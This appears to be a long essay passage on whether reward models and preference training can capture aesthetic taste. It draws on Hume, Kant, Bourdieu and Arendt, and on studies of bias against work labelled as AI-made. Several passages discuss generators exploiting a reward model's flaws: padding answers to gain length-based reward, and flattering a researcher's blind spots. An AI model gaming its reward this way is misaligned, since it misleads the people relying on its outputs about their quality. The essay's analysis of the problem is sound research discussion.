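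A generator could beat GPT-4.1 by writing better ideas in general, without having learned a particular person's taste. A better test is whether people prefer their own generator to one trained for somebody else. The language models passed this test, choosing another model's generator in at most 37% of the 30 comparisons for each combination. The students didn't take it, so it is unknown whether either of them could tell their own generator from the other's.

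The team also removed parts of the system and had Terra compare the results with the full version. The generator lost 51 of 76 comparisons without the personal reward model and 69 without the quality judge. General quality mattered even more than personal taste, at least with Terra as the judge. The training used no KL penalty, so without the quality judge the main safeguards against over-optimisation were the plain-language rewriting and the penalties for bad formatting and excessive length.

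### One standard or many?

The case for a shared standard is strongest when people want the same thing, as even Krea accepts for anatomy and legible lettering. Learning these preferences separately for each user would waste data, and 15 comparisons might not be enough to learn them at all. Some work also has to suit many people at once. A public health poster, for example, can't change for every passer-by, so it may need to be a compromise that most people find acceptable.

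Agreement doesn't prove that the shared standard is right, however. Chamberlain describes a study by Huang and colleagues in which adults and four-year-olds both looked at symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them. She suggests that people may come to like such things partly through exposure. If a reward model favours what most raters grew up seeing, its scores reflect the raters' experience, and the LAION predictor's low scores for most museum art may also reflect the experience of its raters.

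The case for personal models is stronger for pictures, prose style and other work that only one person will use. In the poster example, a model that recognised each user's taste would give everyone their first choice, while the pooled model gives only one person in five theirs. Research may benefit too, because experts who disagree about what is promising work on a wider range of problems.

Personal models carry a greater risk of flattery. A reward model fitted to the ideas a researcher likes will pass on the researcher's blind spots, and training against it makes the generator better at exploiting them. Someone who dislikes negative results will get fewer suggestions that might produce one. TIGER's quality judge limits this by checking ideas against a standard the researcher doesn't control. Poems need less of a check, since a birthday poem may only need to please its recipient.

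Personalisation can also narrow a person's taste. Suppose someone chooses sparse photographs 60% of the time and crowded ones 40% of the time, depending on mood. Training on that person's choices alone, with β at 0.1, would make 98% of the photographs sparse. The user would then have few chances to choose a crowded one, so the next round of data would seem to confirm the preference. If people also grow to like what they often see, the preference itself might become stronger. The fashion website had a small version of this problem because it kept the winning outfit on the screen until another beat it. One visitor soon preferred the current winner to almost every new outfit, and pressed the same key through dozens of pictures.

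A developer can reduce the narrowing by using a larger β, keeping separate profiles for different purposes, and regularly showing pictures from outside the profile. These unfamiliar pictures make the product slightly worse in the short term because the user will reject most of them, so a company that measures success by immediate clicks will be tempted to remove them.

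## Is predicting people's preferences the same as having taste?

The answer depends on what taste is. On David Hume's account, a reward model fitted to the right judges' preferences would be a good guide to the standard of taste. For Immanuel Kant, even a perfect forecast of what people will like is not a judgement of beauty. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's work suggests asking which social group the raters came from.

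### Hume and the choice of judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume points out that nobody believes all tastes are equally right when two works differ enough in quality. Someone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain. Hume is responding to the proverb that it is pointless to dispute about tastes, and to the argument that if beauty is a feeling in the person looking, nobody's feeling can be false.

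In Hume's account, some people judge art better than others, and the standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of these better judges. They have sound sense and notice small differences. They have practised on the art in question, compared many works and freed themselves from prejudice. Hume thinks such people are rare, so averaging the preferences of everyone who clicked on a poem would not produce his standard.

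Hume would also worry about how fast raters work. He writes that a first reading involves "a flutter or hurry of thought", and that some florid kinds of beauty please at first but soon grow tiresome. This is close to Scott Alexander's complaint about phrases that impress untrained readers for half a second. A developer could check for this effect by asking raters to judge the same pair again a week later.

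Hume also faces the problem that troubled Amplify Partners of how to identify good judges without already knowing which works are good. He treats this as a question of fact and illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. Both say it is good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

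The key proves that both men have fine palates without anyone having to settle how good the wine is. Developers could similarly plant a small flaw, such as a plagiarised line, in some of the passages and record which raters notice it. But a rater could notice everything and still like the wrong things. To test whether someone likes the right things, Hume relies on works that people have admired for centuries, such as Homer's. This test again depends on other people's judgement, though at least it draws on many generations rather than one company's staff.

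A reward model might meet several of Hume's conditions. It can learn from more comparisons than any critic could make, and it might well pass the planted-flaw test. But Hume places beauty in the pleasure a person feels, and a reward model can learn to predict preferences without feeling anything. A laboratory instrument could detect the iron in the wine, and even predict what the kinsmen would say, without tasting it. Prediction may be enough for a developer who only needs to know the verdict.

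Hume also accepts that people can differ in taste without anyone being at fault. A reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard for deciding which age is right. If some of the designers' 3–2 splits reflect differences like these, those pairs have no correct answer for a reward model to learn.

### Kant and the forecast of agreement

In *On the Aesthetic Taste*, an extract from his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant separates the pleasant from the beautiful. A man who calls Canary wine pleasant will accept the correction that it is pleasant *to him*. But Kant thinks it would be laughable to call a poem "beautiful for me", because calling it beautiful claims everyone's agreement. The speaker demands that agreement, rather than expecting it because others have agreed before, and thinks those who refuse lack taste.

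A reward model relies on past agreement, because it predicts people's choices from earlier ones. Kant argues in *The Critique of Judgement* that taste can't rest on such agreement, or "a collection of votes". If a hundred people praise a building I dislike, I may begin to doubt my judgement, but their praise can't prove to me that it is beautiful.

Kant describes a host who resembles a reward model. People say the host "has taste" if he knows how to entertain his guests in a way that pleases them all. The host's rules come from experience and usually work, but Kant regards this as knowledge of what is pleasant, so he thinks people who feel differently need not agree.

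The distinction matters in training because the loss function counts disagreement with the raters as error. A reward model can learn that one rater is unusual, but fitting it to the raters' choices can't reveal that the whole pool is wrong, whereas a critic can say that a whole public is wrong. The data also mix Kant's two attitudes, since a rater who clicks "I prefer left" may mean that she likes the picture or that everyone ought to like it. Asking raters about each separately would at least show how often the answers differ.

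Scholars disagree about how to interpret Kant's demand. Harbin (2020), in *Universality Without Normativity*, argues that it is not a claim about what other people ought to feel, and that Kant's theory is plausible only on this reading. Harbin's reading makes the demand less of a command, but Kant's objection to counting votes still applies.

Kant doesn't object to learning from examples, and even says that taste needs them more than any other faculty does, especially works long held in esteem. So on his view, a model's dependence on earlier poems doesn't count against it, but basing its scores on other people's approval does.

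### Bourdieu and the raters' background

*Distinction* (Bourdieu, 1984) reports surveys in which museum visits, concert-going, reading and preferences in the arts were closely linked to education, and secondarily to social origin. People who grow up with art learn its codes early and later mistake this knowledge for instinct. They look at a picture's form, while working-class viewers expect it to serve a purpose and often judge it by whether it is moral or agreeable. "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier", Bourdieu writes, because what people admire reveals their social position.

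If he is right, two groups of raters from different classes would produce two different reward models, and which one people called tasteful would depend largely on social standing. A model fitted to the ratings of hobby photographers, as the LAION predictor partly was, or of graduates of American writing programmes would reproduce that group's taste.

This is awkward for Hume, because practice and comparison take time and schooling. A company that chose raters using his criteria would recruit heavily from one part of society. But the link with education doesn't show that educated taste is only a sign of class. Someone who has studied wine may have had a privileged upbringing and may also be better at detecting a taste of leather in it.

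### Can models learn taste, or only please people?

Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge, told Fast Company that models with taste are inevitable and will arrive "very soon". He thinks qualities that seemed uniquely human, such as creativity and serendipity, have turned out to be "patterns the models can learn". But he criticises people in the industry who expect a smart enough model to reason its way to tasteful work, and says training must also teach models what to care about.

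Ben Huffman of Contra accepts that preference data can improve models' outputs, but says models will never make something tasteful that is both new and resonant, because "they just don't have a pulse".

Chen and Huffman both sell expert judgements. Laboratories have a reason to buy them now if Chen is right, and will need them indefinitely if Huffman is. Huffman expects this work to become a huge job category. Nick Heiner says Surge will keep using experts even if Chen's prediction comes true. Neither view would lead a laboratory to buy fewer judgements, so the two companies' confidence is not much evidence for either.

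Part of Huffman's claim can be tested on people who don't know who made a work. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed readers 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that the two pictures readers most often named as their favourite were both made by AI. If "resonant" means that a work moves people, some AI pictures already qualify. If it means that the maker must be alive, Huffman's definition rules out AI pictures, however good they become. His claim about newness is harder to test, because people can love a picture that does nothing new.

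Celine Nguyen, a writer and designer who has worked at a technology start-up, is more interested in how the industry uses the word. In *Why We Like Things* (2026), she complains that people who invoke taste rarely explain it, and that they treat it like money, as something a person can simply have more of. She also finds it curious that people who expect AI to write novels are convinced taste will stay human. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told her that this conviction comes from anxiety among industry leaders whose own skills are losing value. Chayka, in *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, more harshly calls the industry's talk of taste "taste-washing", an attempt to make unpopular tools look humane. It's Her Factory's *Aesthetic Taste in the AI era* argues that the new talk of taste drops Kant's appeal to everyone's agreement but still uses taste to justify some people's authority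 over others.

Nguyen describes her design education as a kind of pretraining on thousands of images, followed by fine-tuning and RLHF from peers and mentors. She asks what separates her from a model, without arguing that taste is inherently beyond machines. Part of her answer is that people choose what to absorb, often for no practical reason. While designing software, she spent her time looking at avant-garde Belgian fashion from the 1990s. She orders cardamom pastries because she once lived with a woman who baked them.

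She also says that Claude Opus 4.8 hasn't written a story she enjoys more than Lydia Davis's, although Anthropic's models have "read" at least 482,460 books. This is one reader's opinion of a model that newer ones have replaced. Her account of how people acquire taste is more convincing, but it doesn't show what a model can learn to judge, because the same ability can be learned in very different ways.

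The stronger part of her case comes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who read Kant's theory as an account of how people share a world. In this account, a person offers a judgement they can't prove and tries to persuade others of it. If that exchange is part of taste, a reward model that scores a poem 7.3 lacks that part, because a score contains no reasons that could change someone's mind.

### When taste changes

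A scorer fitted to past judgements may give low scores to work that people will later admire. Bourdieu, drawing on the art historian Michael Baxandall, describes how fifteenth-century Italian buyers wanted value for money and prized gold and ultramarine because they were expensive. A reward model trained on those buyers' choices would probably have learned to give higher scores to paintings with expensive blue paint, and it would poorly predict what museum visitors like today.

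Nguyen observes that a backlash usually follows when one preference becomes dominant. Ben Blumenrose, a designer and investor, told Fast Company that he expects people to respond to AI design with stranger and more personal websites.

Preference training could speed up this cycle. Suppose that 90% of readers prefer couplets when no poems use them, but only 30% do when every poem uses them, with a steady decline in between. When half of all poems are in couplets, 60% of readers prefer them, and training with β at 0.1 raises the share of poems in couplets to 98%. At that point, only 31% of readers prefer couplets. If the developer collects fresh choices and retrains from the original model, couplets almost disappear. Most readers then prefer them again, so the next round brings them back. Smaller adjustments would let the share settle at about 64%.

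New data can therefore help a model keep up, provided the developer doesn't overreact to each batch. Recording disagreement may also help, since contest voters were most divided over unconventional photographs and averaging their votes would hide the division. The citation judge did well on papers newer than its training data, but only by about a year. A harder test would fit a scorer to one decade's reviews and check its scores for books that critics dismissed then and admired fifty years later.

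This is mainly a limit of present data. There is also a limit in principle, because no scorer can learn from judgements that nobody has made yet, but critics have the same limit. Hume thought that a bad poet could be fashionable for a while and that people would find him out only with time.

People can also change what others like, but a reward model tends to preserve the preferences it was trained on. Nguyen recounts how the editor Gordon Lish cut most of Raymond Carver's stories to half their intended length and helped turn him from a traditional writer into a celebrated minimalist. A reward model trained on earlier readers' preferences might have scored the uncut versions higher, and RLHF would then have steered a model away from Lish's style. A developer could let a model keep publishing low-scoring work in the hope that readers would come to like it, but that would mean overriding the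 reward model.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Sancho's kinsmen judged the wine correctly and identified what was wrong with it. A reward model can make the correct choice for poor reasons. Singhal and colleagues' reward model apparently did this when it scored answers largely by their length.

Many people can't explain their choices, though someone might expect a person with taste to be able to. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *But where does taste come from?*, quotes a definition of taste as telling good from bad "without necessarily being able to explain why". In *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, Moussa (2026) writes that he can hardly put his own taste into words, even for himself. Bourdieu thinks that even professional valuers usually leave their criteria implicit. Kant would ignore a critic's rules if they proved the beauty of a poem he disliked, just as he would trust his own tongue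 over a list of a dish's ingredients.

A person or a model can have good taste without being able to explain their choices. Choosing for the wrong reasons is more serious, because those choices go wrong when circumstances change. For example, a reward model that favours long answers will keep rewarding length even after the model it trains has learned to pad everything and length is no longer a sign of quality.

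Developers can check whether a reward model favors responses for the wrong reasons by testing one feature at a time, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, without asking the model to explain itself. The problem is a limit of current data and training, so it should shrink as developers test for more of the features that mislead reward models. A score alone would still not count as taste under Arendt's idea of it, even if the score had a sound basis, but that disagreement is about what the word means. A judge model that writes out its reasons comes closer to Arendt's idea, if those reasons actually produced its verdict.

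People's stated reasons for their preferences need the same scrutiny. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) reports that evaluators assessed the same features of a text in opposite ways depending on whether they thought a person or a machine had written it.

### When people know who made it

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans tested how disclosing AI involvement affects readers' evaluations of creative writing in 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants read work by ChatGPT and were told either that AI was involved or that a person had written it. Mentioning AI lowered their evaluations by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Presenting the work as a collaboration, or making the AI seem more human, did not reliably reduce this effect.

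The results varied between experiments. The study's *Online Appendix* describes one experiment with 2,755 people in which the AI label lowered enjoyment but had no clear main effect on ratings of creativity or quality. In the next, with 2,753 people, it lowered all three. Readers also thought that AI-labelled work had taken less effort. When the researchers adjusted for perceived effort, the label's effect became positive, which suggests that people were partly rating the effort they imagined behind the text. But the cause could also run the other way, since a reader who dislikes a story may decide that it took little effort.

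*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that author labels had no reliable effect on how readers rated two very short stories for enjoyment, creativity and originality, or on their willingness to recommend them. Readers estimated that the stories had taken about two and a half hours to write when the label named a human author, and far less when it named an AI. With 254 participants divided among three conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a 6% penalty, but it does show that a label can greatly change beliefs about effort without changing enjoyment as much.

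Haverals and Martin used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which version better matched a style such as Cockney. Some saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw the labels swapped:

| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models' choices of GPT-4's version |
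|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. On Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two percentages, the effect was fairly small for people (0.28) and fairly large for models (0.70). The human passages carried Queneau's name, so some people may have deferred to a famous author. The models' bias persisted when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but the researchers didn't run that check on people. Either way, developers who use a model as a judge should hide who wrote each text.

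The pattern extends beyond prose. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people liked the same paintings less, and rated them less beautiful, novel and meaningful, when they were labelled as AI-made. A 2025 review, *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, describes the same tendency for music and choreography.

People still guess whether a picture is AI-made when the label is removed. In the Astral Codex Ten test, 9,152 people judged whether their favourite picture was human-made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their favourite, after adjusting for differences between people and between pictures. The link was positive for all 50 pictures. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% of favourites were AI-made, and many of these people believed a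 human had made their favourite.

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may assume a person made it because they find it moving. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) found a similar link in Czech poetry and could not determine its direction either. If the first explanation is right, even preference data from unlabelled work partly reflects raters' feelings about AI.

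Hume would call these effects prejudice, because he thought a critic should consider only the object itself. That seems fair when a label changes which passage sounds more Cockney. It is less convincing for a birthday poem from a friend, which is worth having largely because the friend wrote it.

None of this limits prediction in principle. A developer could include the maker of each work in the reward model's input, and the model could learn to lower its predicted rating by the usual penalty for AI work. But no amount of training will make a model's poem the work of a human being. That isn't a lack of taste in the ordinary sense of judging well. Someone with excellent taste may give a friend a birthday poem from a shop, and the poem won't be the giver's own work either.
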